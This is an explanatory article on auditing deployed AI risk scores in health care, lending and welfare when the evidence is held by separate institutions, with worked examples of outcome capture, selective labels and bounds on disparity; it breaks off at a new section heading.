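# Checking AI systems when the evidence is held by separate institutions

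## What must an overseer know, and who holds it?

Hospitals, lenders, welfare agencies and chatbot companies use AI systems to score or advise people, and an *overseer* has to check that the systems work and treat people fairly. The overseer may be an outside auditor, a regulator, a committee inside a hospital or another piece of software. Overseers work from records, which are rarely all in one place. The developer has the model, the institution that uses it has records of the decisions, and a third body may have the only record of what happened to the person afterwards. A record's *custodian* is the institution that holds it and decides, within the law, who may use it.

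When separate institutions hold the evidence, researchers can run the same test inside each one and share only the results (federated evaluation), match a person's records across institutions (record linkage), or use cryptography to compute a joint answer without any party revealing its data (secure computation). Which method helps depends on which record is missing and why.

### A readmission score at Duke

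Duke University Health System, which runs three hospitals in North Carolina, uses an electronic health record from Epic. Epic also supplies a score from 0 to 100 for a patient's risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Duke switched the score on in November 2017, and Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record*, tracked it across the discharges of 112,409 adult patients in 2018 and 2019. The software recalculated the score every four hours, and doctors and case managers saw it in their patient lists in red, yellow or green. The team set the red threshold to catch the top quarter of patients because staff estimated they could give extra help for about a quarter of discharges.

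This monitoring was careful, with a working group that met every quarter, but it had gaps. Epic's terms kept the team from publishing the model's variables or their weights. The team had data on how staff responded to high scores only for general medicine. It also counted a return only when the patient came back to one of Duke's three hospitals, so a patient who was readmitted elsewhere was counted as not readmitted. To find those patients, the team would have needed claims data from insurers, which Duke did not have. *Data-driven insights into interhospital care fragmentation* puts returns to a different hospital at roughly 20–30% of unplanned readmissions.

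Many hospitals are in Duke's position. The US health department's technology-policy office reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 (ASTP, 2025). The models came from health-record vendors, other companies and hospitals' own staff. Three-quarters of hospitals reported that more than one body was accountable for evaluating the models.

### Six records and their custodians

A full check of a score like Duke's needs six records for each patient.

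An overseer first needs to know the *model version*, including the thresholds in force that day. Gallagher and colleagues write that Epic built its model on data from 4 hospitals. Hwang, Schuepfer and colleagues (2021) tested an Epic readmission score at the cantonal hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, and write in *External validation of EPIC's Risk of Unplanned Readmission model* that Epic built it on data from 26. A reader of the two papers cannot tell whether the teams had different versions or one description is wrong.

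An overseer must also see the model's *inputs* to spot variables that may be uninformative at a particular hospital. The Duke team noticed that one variable was whether the patient had any prior order for an electrocardiogram. Almost everyone admitted to Duke has one, so the variable probably contributed little to predictions there.

The *output* is the score itself. There is a new score every four hours, so the overseer has to know which one was used. Duke used each patient's highest score during the stay.

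An overseer must also know *what staff did with the score*. If a red score prompts a follow-up visit that keeps the patient out of hospital, the tally will count a good warning as a false alarm. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look beyond the model, treats how physicians incorporate an AI tool's recommendations into triage as a separate audit target.

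The last two are the patient's *group* and the *later outcome*. Group means a protected attribute, such as race, sex or disability. The law restricts unequal treatment based on these attributes.

The usual custodians differ by sector, and local arrangements vary a good deal:

| Record | Health care | Lending | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | Vendor; the hospital for its own thresholds | Score developer or the lender's modelling team | The agency or its contractor |
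| Inputs | Hospital health record | Lender's application file; credit bureau | Agency case file; tax and population registers |
| Output | Hospital | Lender | Agency |
| What staff did | Hospital, often in free-text notes | Lender's underwriting notes | Caseworker's file |
| Protected attribute | Hospital or insurer, often incomplete | US mortgage lenders; for most other US credit, usually nobody | Statistics office or population register |
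| Later outcome | Any hospital the patient enters; insurer; death register | Lender, for loans it made; credit bureau, for debts elsewhere | Agency; appeal tribunals; other services the person turns to |

In all three sectors, one institution holds the evidence on output and staff action. The problems are mostly at the top of the table, which covers the model, and at the bottom, which covers the person's group and later life.

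The pattern holds for AI more broadly. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, cite earlier work finding that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort the evidence on language-based systems into three kinds. The companies that host models mostly know where customers have built them in, and application developers know how people use the result. Evidence of impact has to come from incident reports, surveys of the people affected and public statistics. Stein and colleagues want governments to link the three, since a count of incidents without a count of uses says little about risk. (Chatbots and agents divide their evidence in further ways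 of their own.)

### How records come apart

In a *horizontal split*, institutions hold the same kinds of record about different people. Duke and Lucerne, for example, each have scores, inputs and same-hospital returns for their own patients. Each can compute a meaningful figure alone, and the overseer then has to combine or compare the figures.

A *vertical split*, where institutions hold different kinds of records about the same people, is worse. For example, the hospital has the score and the insurer has the bill from another hospital. Neither can compute the figure alone, however many patients it has, because it lacks part of every patient's record.

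The records needed for a check may also not all exist at the same time. A hospital must wait 30 days to know whether a patient was readmitted within that period, and a loan can take years to go bad. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, note that the true outcomes of deployed systems may be delayed or never become available. Other records are deleted before an auditor needs them. If a lender deletes declined applications after two years, an auditor cannot examine them in the third. Records are also lost when the software overwrites its scores every few hours. At Lucerne the AUROC (a measure of how well a score ranks people, defined below) ranged from 0.527 to 0.677 depending on when in the stay the software computed the score, and the admission-day scores differed clearly from those on the morning of discharge. A hospital that archived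 only the last score could not determine how good the earlier ones were, though staff may have acted on them.

### What the measures count

Take an invented hospital that scores 1,000 patients and flags a quarter of them. The overall rates are close to Duke's.

| | Flagged, returned | Flagged, did not return | Not flagged, returned | Not flagged, did not return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A (600) | 40 | 110 | 20 | 430 |
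| Group B (400) | 20 | 80 | 30 | 270 |
| All (1,000) | 60 | 190 | 50 | 700 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the event whom the system flagged, here 60 of 110, or 55%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who had the event, here 60 of 250, or 24%. Duke's PPV was between 22% and 25%.

*AUROC* uses the whole score instead of the flag. Pairing each of the 110 patients who returned with each of the 890 who did not gives 97,900 pairs. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient who returned had the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC at Duke's hospitals was between 0.716 and 0.760. An archive that holds flags but no scores allows only a coarse version of AUROC, which is 0.67 for the counts above.

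*Disparity* is the difference between two groups in a rate, and its size depends on which rate is compared. The tool flags 25% of group A and 25% of group B, so the disparity in flag rates is zero. But it flags 40 of the 60 people in group A who returned (67%) and only 20 of the 50 in group B (40%), a disparity in sensitivity of 27 points. An overseer who knew each person's group and whether they were flagged, but not whether they returned, would see no disparity and pass the tool.

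The choice of rate can itself be disputed. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. Both sides had data on the outcomes but reached opposite conclusions. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in each group.

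### Why the model is not enough

Much of the argument about audits concerns how much access auditors should have to the model, from queries alone to its internal workings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much each kind of access helps. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and had a second network, standing in for the auditor, estimate the gap in average prediction between two groups. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimate more than deeper access to the classifiers' internal workings did. But "data" in the study means queries put to the model, and the gap it estimates is the same kind of measure as a difference in flag rates. The flag rates in the table are equal, so no amount of access, data or computing power in this sense would reveal the 27 points.

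A model maps inputs to outputs, and it doesn't contain what happens to people afterwards, such as whether a patient went back into hospital. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, an essay from a group that builds privacy software, gives the example of a streaming service, which has a record of the film it recommended at bedtime but not of whether the viewer then slept badly. OpenMined compares tests on the model to the test-tube stage of a drug trial. The later stage, observing the effects on people, needs third parties who hold records of their welfare.

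*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a well-known American case in which health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted future cost instead of medical need. Less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. To find this, researchers had to see each patient's score, race and health together.

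Vadlamani and colleagues list five types of auditor, from internal teams who can see everything in the model to ordinary users who see only its answers, and conclude that no single actor has complete visibility. Even the internal team, which may have the best view of the model, may know little about the patients.

### Three things "verify" can mean

An overseer may want to *estimate* a quantity, such as a sensitivity of about 55%, with a margin for chance. This demands the most from the records, because it requires outcomes for everyone or for a fair sample. Altering the records can also spoil the estimate. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one for reoffending and one for health coverage, under several kinds of restricted access. Even for one of the simplest audit tasks, comparing rates between groups, they found that stripping down or anonymising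 individual records could raise the error enough to make the verdict unreliable.

The overseer may instead settle for *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the available data. Suppose insurers tell the invented hospital that 30 more of its patients were admitted to other hospitals, but not which 30. That makes 140 patients who returned to a hospital. If the tool had flagged all 30, its sensitivity is 90 of 140, or 64%. If it had flagged none, it is 60 of 140, or 43%. The range is wide, but nobody had to match patient records to calculate it, and the tool would meet a 40% standard whichever 30 patients they were.

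The third possibility is to *confirm* a developer's claim. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74 for its readmission score. Hwang and colleagues measured 0.692 at Lucerne, just inside that range, though they judged that the score's performance did not meet expectations. The Lucerne result doesn't settle whether Epic's figure was right for the American hospitals it described, because Lucerne's patients differed and were readmitted far less often (5.1%, against 16.9% in Epic's development sample).

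An overseer may also want to confirm only that a developer is answering queries honestly. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor could catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for this, whereas in their fairness experiment it did little to help assess outcomes.

OpenMined distinguishes validation of a developer's claims from coverage, which concerns questions that outsiders think the developer missed. An overseer who only validates those claims lets the developer choose the questions. For example, Duke's reported accuracy could be correct about returns to Duke without showing how many flagged patients fell ill at all.

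### Evidence elsewhere, and evidence nobody recorded

All of this assumes that the missing record exists. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, distinguish two problems that look alike to an overseer. The first is silos, where several teams watch the same system on separate dashboards and no one has a complete view. The second is missing instrumentation, where an organisation deploys a system without logging what it would need to answer later questions, and by the time someone asks them, the evidence is "permanently lost".

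Srivastava and Sah give the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model in a randomised order so that it could compare patients with and without it. It also logs every time a clinician overrides the model, monitors for drift and keeps an audit trail that outsiders can inspect. Hospital B let clinicians use the model when they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that A can defend its decision to deploy the model and B cannot. They add that evidence goes out of date, because once a vendor retrains a model, earlier trials are evidence about a different model.

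The paper proposes a conceptual framework but does not test it against real governance decisions, and its silos are teams inside one organisation. A chief executive can order two departments to share a dashboard, but requiring a hospital and an insurer to share one takes a contract or a law, and privacy law may forbid it. Silos between institutions are therefore harder to open than the paper suggests. The distinction still applies here, and it matters more because the methods for working across custodians can only use records that exist.

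The same study can lack some evidence because another institution holds it and other evidence because nobody recorded it. *Development and external validation of a prediction model for 90-day readmission*, which studied elderly patients with chronic lung disease and heart complications, mostly captured readmissions to the original hospital. Insurance claims could supply the readmissions to other hospitals. The hospitals also recorded deaths within 90 days inconsistently, and linking records won't fix that unless a death register covers the same patients. Lending offers a clearer example of evidence that doesn't exist. No institution has a record of whether a declined applicant would have repaid the loan, because the loan was never made.

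An outsider sometimes can't tell whether evidence is held elsewhere or was never recorded. Gallagher and colleagues say that data on staff interventions were "not available" outside general medicine, which could mean that the details are in case managers' notes or that nobody wrote them down. Nor can we assume that hospitals routinely collect such data. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that 58.1% evaluated and monitored their models after putting them into use in 2024. Duke could in principle still ask insurers for their 2018 claims, but it can't obtain a case manager's reason for passing over a red score from any institution if no one recorded it at the time.

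## How wrong is an accuracy figure when outcomes are recorded elsewhere?

Duke's figures missed the patients who returned to other hospitals. The error that such a gap causes in an accuracy figure depends on *outcome capture*, the share of real events that appear in the records the overseer can see. It also depends on whose events are missing, which is harder to find out.

### A thousand patients

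Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to score 1,000 patients for their risk of a heart attack in the coming year, and the tool flags 200 of them. Of the flagged patients, 60 have a heart attack, and so do 40 of the other 800. The tool's sensitivity is 60% (60 of the 100 patients who had heart attacks), and its positive predictive value (PPV) is 30% (60 of the 200 flagged patients).

Suppose the hospital records only half of the heart attacks, among flagged and unflagged patients alike. Its records then show 30 heart attacks among flagged patients and 20 among unflagged patients. Sensitivity is still 60% (30 of 50), but PPV falls from 30% to 15% because 30 correct warnings now look like false alarms.

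Now suppose the hospital records 75% of the heart attacks among flagged patients and 25% among the rest. This could happen if staff book flagged patients into the hospital's own clinics and those patients return to the hospital when they fall ill. The records would contain 45 heart attacks among flagged patients and 10 among the rest, so sensitivity would appear to be 82%. The table also includes the reverse case and an AUROC calculated from the flags alone.

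| What the hospital sees | Events seen, flagged | Events seen, not flagged | Sensitivity | PPV | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every event | 60 | 40 | 60% | 30% | 0.72 |
| Half of events in both groups | 30 | 20 | 60% | 15% | 0.71 |
| 75% among flagged, 25% among the rest | 45 | 10 | 82% | 23% | 0.83 |
| 25% among flagged, 75% among the rest | 15 | 30 | 33% | 8% | 0.57 |

In each of the last three rows, the hospital records about half of all events (45% to 55%), yet the apparent sensitivity ranges from 33% to 82%. So an auditor who knows only that a hospital records about half of heart attacks can't correct its sensitivity figure.

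Missing events can only lower the apparent PPV, which equals the true PPV multiplied by the capture rate among flagged patients. The hospital's PPV figure is therefore a minimum for the true PPV, provided the hospital records no false heart attacks. Apparent sensitivity can be too high or too low, depending on the ratio between the capture rates for flagged and unflagged patients. A hospital that recorded 30% of events among flagged patients and 10% among the rest would also report a sensitivity of 82%.

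### How many patients go elsewhere

Medicare, the US public insurer for people over 65, pays for care at many hospitals, so its claims show where patients went. *Association of Fragmented Readmissions and Electronic Information Sharing With Discharge Destination* (Turbow, Ali and colleagues, 2023) used 2018 claims for patients first admitted with heart failure, pneumonia or one of several other conditions. Of 275,189 readmissions within 30 days, 31.6% were to a different hospital. Among patients without Alzheimer's disease, those who went to a different hospital had 24% higher odds of dying during the second stay than those who went back to the same one, after adjustment for differences between the patients and hospitals.

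Hospitals could learn of these returns through a health information exchange, a network for sharing records electronically. But only 14.3% of the returns to a different hospital were between two hospitals known to share an exchange. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Turbow and colleagues counted hospitals that hadn't answered the survey as not sharing one.

Capture also varies by place. Turbow, Uppal and colleagues (2022), in *Association of distance between hospitals and volume of shared admissions*, counted readmissions for any reason within the same calendar year in six states. Overall 32.6% involved two hospitals, but the share was 11.0% in Vermont, which had 13 hospitals in the sample, and 36.0% in Maryland, which had 50 that were much closer together. If hospitals missed these returns evenly, a tool with a true PPV of 30% would appear to have one of 27% in Vermont and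 19% in Maryland. A regulator comparing the two could easily conclude that the tool worked worse in Maryland. (Both studies count every hospital separately. A group like Duke, which sees returns to any of its three hospitals, should miss somewhat fewer.)

The error also varies between groups of patients. Counts reported by Turbow, Ali and colleagues imply that 35.5% of Black patients' returns were to a different hospital, compared with 30.7% of white patients' returns. A hospital using only its own records would therefore tend to understate the tool's PPV more for Black patients.

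The two Chinese hospitals in *Development and external validation of a prediction model for 90-day readmission* reported readmission rates of 20.6% and 29.7%. According to the paper, the hospitals may have differed in how completely they recorded readmissions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences in recording, but measuring how much would require a regional database.

### When the hospital record flatters the model

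The thousand-patient example doesn't show whether real hospitals miss events evenly, but an earlier result from Massachusetts suggests that they don't. For *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) linked the records of two hospital networks to Medicare claims from 2007 to 2017. The patients were 65 or older and had a cardiovascular condition or took medication for one. The team trained models on 180,950 patients in one network and tested them on 103,061 in the other. The models predicted whether a patient would have a major cardiovascular event (a heart attack or stroke), have major bleeding, or die within a year.

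Kar and colleagues split the patients by *continuity*, meaning how much of a patient's care the network's own records contain. They used a published algorithm that estimates this from signs such as routine check-ups and repeated visits to the same doctor. The top fifth formed the high-continuity group and everyone else the low-continuity group. They then scored the predictions twice, once against the outcomes in the hospital record and once against the outcomes in the record and the claims together. These are the results in the test network:

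| Continuity | Outcome | Share of events in hospital record | AUROC, hospital record only | AUROC, claims added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low (80% of patients) | Cardiovascular event | 28.1% | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| Low | Major bleeding | 24.1% | 0.662 | 0.567 |
| Low | Death | 80.5% | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| High (20% of patients) | Cardiovascular event | 59.9% | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| High | Major bleeding | 55.4% | 0.703 | 0.635 |
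| High | Death | 88.5% | 0.848 | 0.849 |

Across both networks, the hospital record held only 21.0% to 28.1% of the non-fatal events in the low-continuity group. In the test network, it showed 7.5% of these patients having a cardiovascular event within the year, when the true figure was at least 26.8%. An overseer with only the hospital record would have found the cardiovascular model passable, with an AUROC of 0.750, but adding the claims lowered that to 0.659. The bleeding model's AUROC was 0.567, not much better than guessing.

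If the hospital record missed events evenly across patients, AUROC would move slightly towards 0.5, because the missed events would be counted as non-events, as in the second row of the thousand-patient table. Here the hospital record pushed AUROC up by 0.09, so it probably held a larger share of the events among patients with high scores. This may be because patients who often use the network have more diagnoses on file, which tends to raise their scores, and are more likely to go there with their next heart attack than patients who get most of their care elsewhere. If so, the model partly predicts who uses the hospital. Records held elsewhere also affect the model's inputs. Kar and colleagues point out that if another provider diagnosed a patient's irregular heartbeat, the network's model treats the patient as not having one.

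The figure for death barely changed because the hospitals didn't rely on return visits to learn whether patients had died. Their death data came partly from the US Social Security Administration, which covers people wherever they die. Hospitals without such a source can miss deaths that happen elsewhere. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) point out in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* that a hospital may be unable to tell whether a patient with no visits a year later is alive.

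The study covers older patients in two urban networks, and its data end in 2017, so the exact figures may not apply to other patients or later years. But the error was largest for the 80% of patients whose records were least complete, and an audit of ordinary care would mostly cover such patients.

### Testing only on well-recorded patients

Linking records to claims would fix the problem directly, but Kar and colleagues note that privacy rules and data agreements often rule it out. Their fallback is to build models only on high-continuity patients. They argue that these patients are not much sicker than the rest, since someone with few records in one network may have many in another. An overseer could likewise test only on high-continuity patients. This would reduce the error but not remove it. Even in the top fifth for continuity, the test network's records lacked 40% of cardiovascular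 events, and AUROC was still 0.033 too high.

In *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) have since worked out how complete a record needs to be. They used Florida hospital records linked to claims from Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes. To score the completeness of a patient's hospital record, they calculate the share of outpatient visits in the claims that also appear in the record, do the same for hospital stays, and average the two. A patient whose hospital record includes 2 of their 10 outpatient visits and their only hospital stay scores 60%. If a patient had only one kind of visit, the score uses that kind alone.

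The average score was 20%, and 91.9% of patients scored below 50%. Lee and colleagues left out patients who scored zero, and including them would lower the average. Among privately insured patients in Louisiana, the average was 31%.

They then compared 42 conditions and medicines in the hospital record with the linked data. Above a score of about 30%, the two agreed well enough for research use. That probably doesn't extend to the outcomes an overseer cares about most. Diabetes comes up at visit after visit, so a record with a third of the visits will usually mention it, but a heart attack may appear only in the record of one hospital stay.

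Lee and colleagues also trained a model to identify patients above the 30% line from the hospital record alone, for use where no claims are available. Its AUROC was 0.77. At first, the model wrongly excluded 60% of the Hispanic patients who had sufficiently complete records, compared with 35% of the white patients. After the team corrected for this, it wrongly excluded 46% of the Hispanic patients and 50% of the white patients. An overseer who tested a tool only on patients selected by the original model would have had too few Hispanic patients, and might not have noticed.

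Insurance claims are incomplete too, because they omit care that patients paid for themselves or that insurers never heard about. Matching claims to hospital records introduces further errors.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Even a complete set of records is incomplete on the day of the audit if some outcomes are still to come. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after they went into use. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time. The delay before an outcome appeared in the records varied a great deal:

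| System | Typical delay | AUROC before deployment | First 6 months | After 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on the ward | 1–3 days | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Kopanitsa describes label latency, the wait for outcomes, as a governance failure, because a system can keep running while it gets worse and nobody has the outcomes to prove it. This seems too strong for the ward system, where a three-day wait hardly matters when the decline takes months. Latency matters more for the scan and diagnosis systems, and far more for loans.

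AUROC was also slow to show the problem. In the ward and sepsis systems, it fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, but the predicted risks had already drifted from the real ones. The usual measure of this drift is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A lower slope means that high predictions are too high and low predictions too low. In the ward system, the slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 in the first six months and to 0.71 after that. Staff who act when the predicted risk passes a fixed threshold would have been acting on the wrong patients, or the wrong number of them, while the AUROC still looked acceptable.

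An overseer who doesn't want to wait for outcomes can monitor signals that don't depend on them. Kopanitsa found that missing inputs and late-arriving data tended to increase before or alongside the loss of calibration. This is only an association, observed in four systems at one organisation. An overseer can use a rise in missing inputs to decide when to check a system, but not to work out its current sensitivity.

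An audit done early will miss later events if it counts everyone without an event so far as a non-event. Ten days into a 30-day window, the records contain only the early events. If the tool is best at spotting patients who deteriorate quickly, most of the missing events will be among patients it didn't flag, and its sensitivity will look too high for the same reason as in the 82% row. The simple remedy is to leave out every patient whose 30 days aren't up.

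### Outcomes that never happen

Neither waiting nor joining records can show whether a refused borrower would have defaulted. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017. Their main example was bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses. A court can't observe whether a defendant it keeps in jail would have missed the trial.

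Lenders mostly test their scoring models on the applicants they accepted. To find out how misleading this is, a lender has to accept some applicants it would normally refuse. Monedo, which made small loans in Spain, did this by approving 1,967 applications at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these loans went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of missed payments, compared with 39% of loans to applicants accepted in the normal way.

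Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to get a true AUROC to check other methods against. Testing on accepted applicants alone was typically wrong by 0.12. A standard correction, which gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones, did no better (0.13), and it can't help with types of applicant the lender never accepts. Their own method assigns each refused applicant an outcome at random, according to an estimated risk of default, and averages over many draws. That cut the error to 0.01. But the method depends on the estimated risks being reasonable, and it did less well in simulations where staff had overridden the scores for reasons missing from the data.

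Another lender may have accepted some of the refused applicants, and a credit bureau would then have a record of whether they repaid. This evidence is useful, but it concerns a different loan on different terms, and it covers only the applicants who got one.

In medicine, doctors select whose outcomes are recorded when they decide whom to test. An untested patient often goes down in the data as healthy, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* notes that this label may mean only that no test was done. Leaving untested patients out can also make an accuracy figure misleading. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) which emergency patients would need a stent or bypass. That outcome was recorded only for patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination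 of the heart's arteries. Among them, AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770. For the untested patients, Schubert and colleagues used major cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute outcome, and AUROC was 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance.

The comparison is imperfect because the outcomes differ, but the paper has a good explanation for the reversal. Doctors rarely order the examination for someone with a normal-looking ECG unless something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Tested patients with a normal-looking ECG therefore tend to have other evidence of disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal-looking one as a warning. That warning is false for untested patients, who mostly lack the other evidence.

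The effect was strongest in a model trained on unstable angina, a condition that can leave the ECG unchanged. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in its lowest tenth of scores had a major cardiac event, compared with 5.7% in its highest tenth. Models trained on types of heart attack that tend to show up on an ECG kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709. Finding this out required the follow-up records of untested patients, which couldn't show what the examination would have found but were enough to show that the models were unsafe to use on these patients.

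An AI tool can also cause outcomes to go unrecorded, which can make it look less accurate than it is. Corbin and colleagues simulated a tool that issues alerts against ordering blood tests with predictable results. If doctors comply, the records contain only the uncertain cases. The tool's AUROC then appeared up to 20% lower than it was, which could lead a hospital to switch off a tool that was working. They propose withholding a small random share of the alerts, say 5%, and counting each of the resulting tests 20 times. In the simulation, this recovered the true AUROC.

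Random alerts and random loans both have to be arranged in advance, and they have drawbacks. For example, two-thirds of Monedo's random loans went bad. Courts can hardly release defendants at random, but it may help that some judges are stricter than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a defendant whom one judge would detain might have gone free under another. If cases are assigned to judges more or less by chance, researchers can learn from the lenient judges' records how some of the people detained by strict judges would have behaved, but they can't learn this about defendants whom every judge would detain.

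Without such variation, an overseer has to make assumptions or accept a range. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that the data alone can't determine a model's average error, or any disparity that depends on the outcome. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them default. The default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, to 46%, if all of them would have.

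## Can unequal treatment be measured when the records cannot be joined?

A lender's records may lack applicants' race as well as the outcomes of those it refused. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a lender approves two racial groups at different rates. The lender has the decisions, names and addresses. The Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up of each district and of people with each common surname, but it has no loan decisions. This is a vertical split, and the two files share no identifier, such as a social security number, that could be used to join them.

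Both files contain districts and surnames. Either variable can serve as a *proxy*, a recorded variable that helps an overseer guess an unrecorded one. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows how much an overseer can learn from two such files.

They prove that the files determine the disparity in approval rates only if the proxy is perfect or close to it, meaning that for nearly every value of the proxy, everyone belongs to the same group or everyone received the same decision. If a district has both groups and both decisions, the files are consistent with more than one disparity. Larger files don't help, because the ambiguity would remain even if the overseer knew every district's make-up and approval rate exactly. Disparities in sensitivity and positive predictive value have the same problem.

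### Two districts

Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two districts. It approved 250 in district 1 (50%) and 450 in district 2 (90%). Group B makes up 90% of district 1 and 10% of district 2, and everyone else belongs to group A. If the applicants have the same group proportions as their districts, group A has 50 applicants in district 1 and 450 in district 2.

A's approval rate is lowest if as many of the refusals as possible went to A's applicants. The lender refused 250 people in district 1, so all 50 of A's applicants there could be among them. It refused only 50 people in district 2, so at least 400 of A's 450 applicants there got a loan. In that case, A has 400 approvals among 500 applicants, or 80%. The lender approved 700 people in total, so B has the other 300 approvals. B's approval rate is then 60%, which is 20 points lower than A's.

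The overseer finds A's highest possible rate by assigning as many approvals as possible to A. Each district has enough approvals to cover all its applicants from A. A then has 500 approvals (100%) and B has 200 (40%), so A leads by 60 points. The true lead is between 20 and 60 points. The overseer can therefore tell that A did better without knowing any applicant's race, but can't tell exactly how large the lead is.

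Now suppose B makes up 60% of district 1 and 40% of district 2, so that A has 200 applicants in the first and 300 in the second. All 200 could be among the 250 refusals in district 1. In district 2, at most 50 of A's 300 applicants were refused, so at least 250 got a loan. A's lowest possible approval rate is therefore 250 of 500, or 50%. B then has 450 approvals (90%), and A trails by 40 points. At A's highest possible rate, it again has 500 approvals and B has 200, so A leads by 60 points. The bounds run from −40 to +60, so the overseer can't tell which group did better. The lender's file is the same as before, but the district is now a worse guide to a person's group.

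The general formula does the same counting with shares. For each value *z* of the proxy (here, each district), let *w* be its share of all applicants, *q* its approval rate and *p* the group's share of its applicants. Let *P* be the group's share of all applicants. The group's approval rate then lies between these two values, where Σ means adding up over all values of the proxy:

- lowest: Σ *w* × max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ÷ *P*
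- highest: Σ *w* × min(*p*, *q*) ÷ *P*

In the first example, A's lowest rate is (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 0.5, or 80%. A's smallest lead is its lowest rate minus B's highest, and its largest lead is its highest rate minus B's lowest. Kallus and colleagues show that both extremes can occur, so nobody can narrow the bounds without more data or an extra assumption. This simple formula doesn't extend to three or more groups, but a computer can find the bounds by optimisation.

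### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on two datasets that include race, so they could hide race and then check the bounds against the true values. The first was the public record of US mortgage applications. They used white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants from 2011 and 2012 with incomes up to $100,000. One file had the decisions for a random 14,903 applications, and the other had race for the full set. They used county, income, or both as proxies.

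The bounds contained the true disparity every time, but they were wide. When the team compared each group with everyone else, the bounds included zero whichever proxy it used. Adding income to county barely narrowed the bounds. Sampling error was small, so a bigger sample would not have narrowed them much either.

For the income proxy, the team then also assumed that the racial make-up of approved applicants, and of refused ones, changes only gradually with income. This narrowed the bounds enough to show that white applicants were approved at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate. But the size of any gap stayed unclear, and no one can confirm the assumption from the two files.

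The second test, which involved the blood thinner warfarin, went better. The right dose of warfarin varies widely between patients. The team had data on 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over a few weeks. They built an algorithm that recommended either a high dose (more than 35 mg a week) or a low one. They then split the patients into two halves, with race in one file and the doses in the other. They measured the racial disparity in sensitivity, which is how often the algorithm recommended a high dose to patients who needed one.

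With variants of two genes as the proxy, the bounds for Asian patients lay entirely below zero. This meant that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. Adding the patients' current medications as a proxy also showed that the algorithm favoured Black patients compared with everyone else. Whether it favoured white or Black patients when the two groups were compared with each other stayed unclear throughout.

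The genetic proxy worked because the variants are closely related to both race and the right dose. They were also among the algorithm's inputs, so they helped predict its recommendations. An overseer will rarely have a proxy this good, because public bodies that record race seldom record genotypes.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

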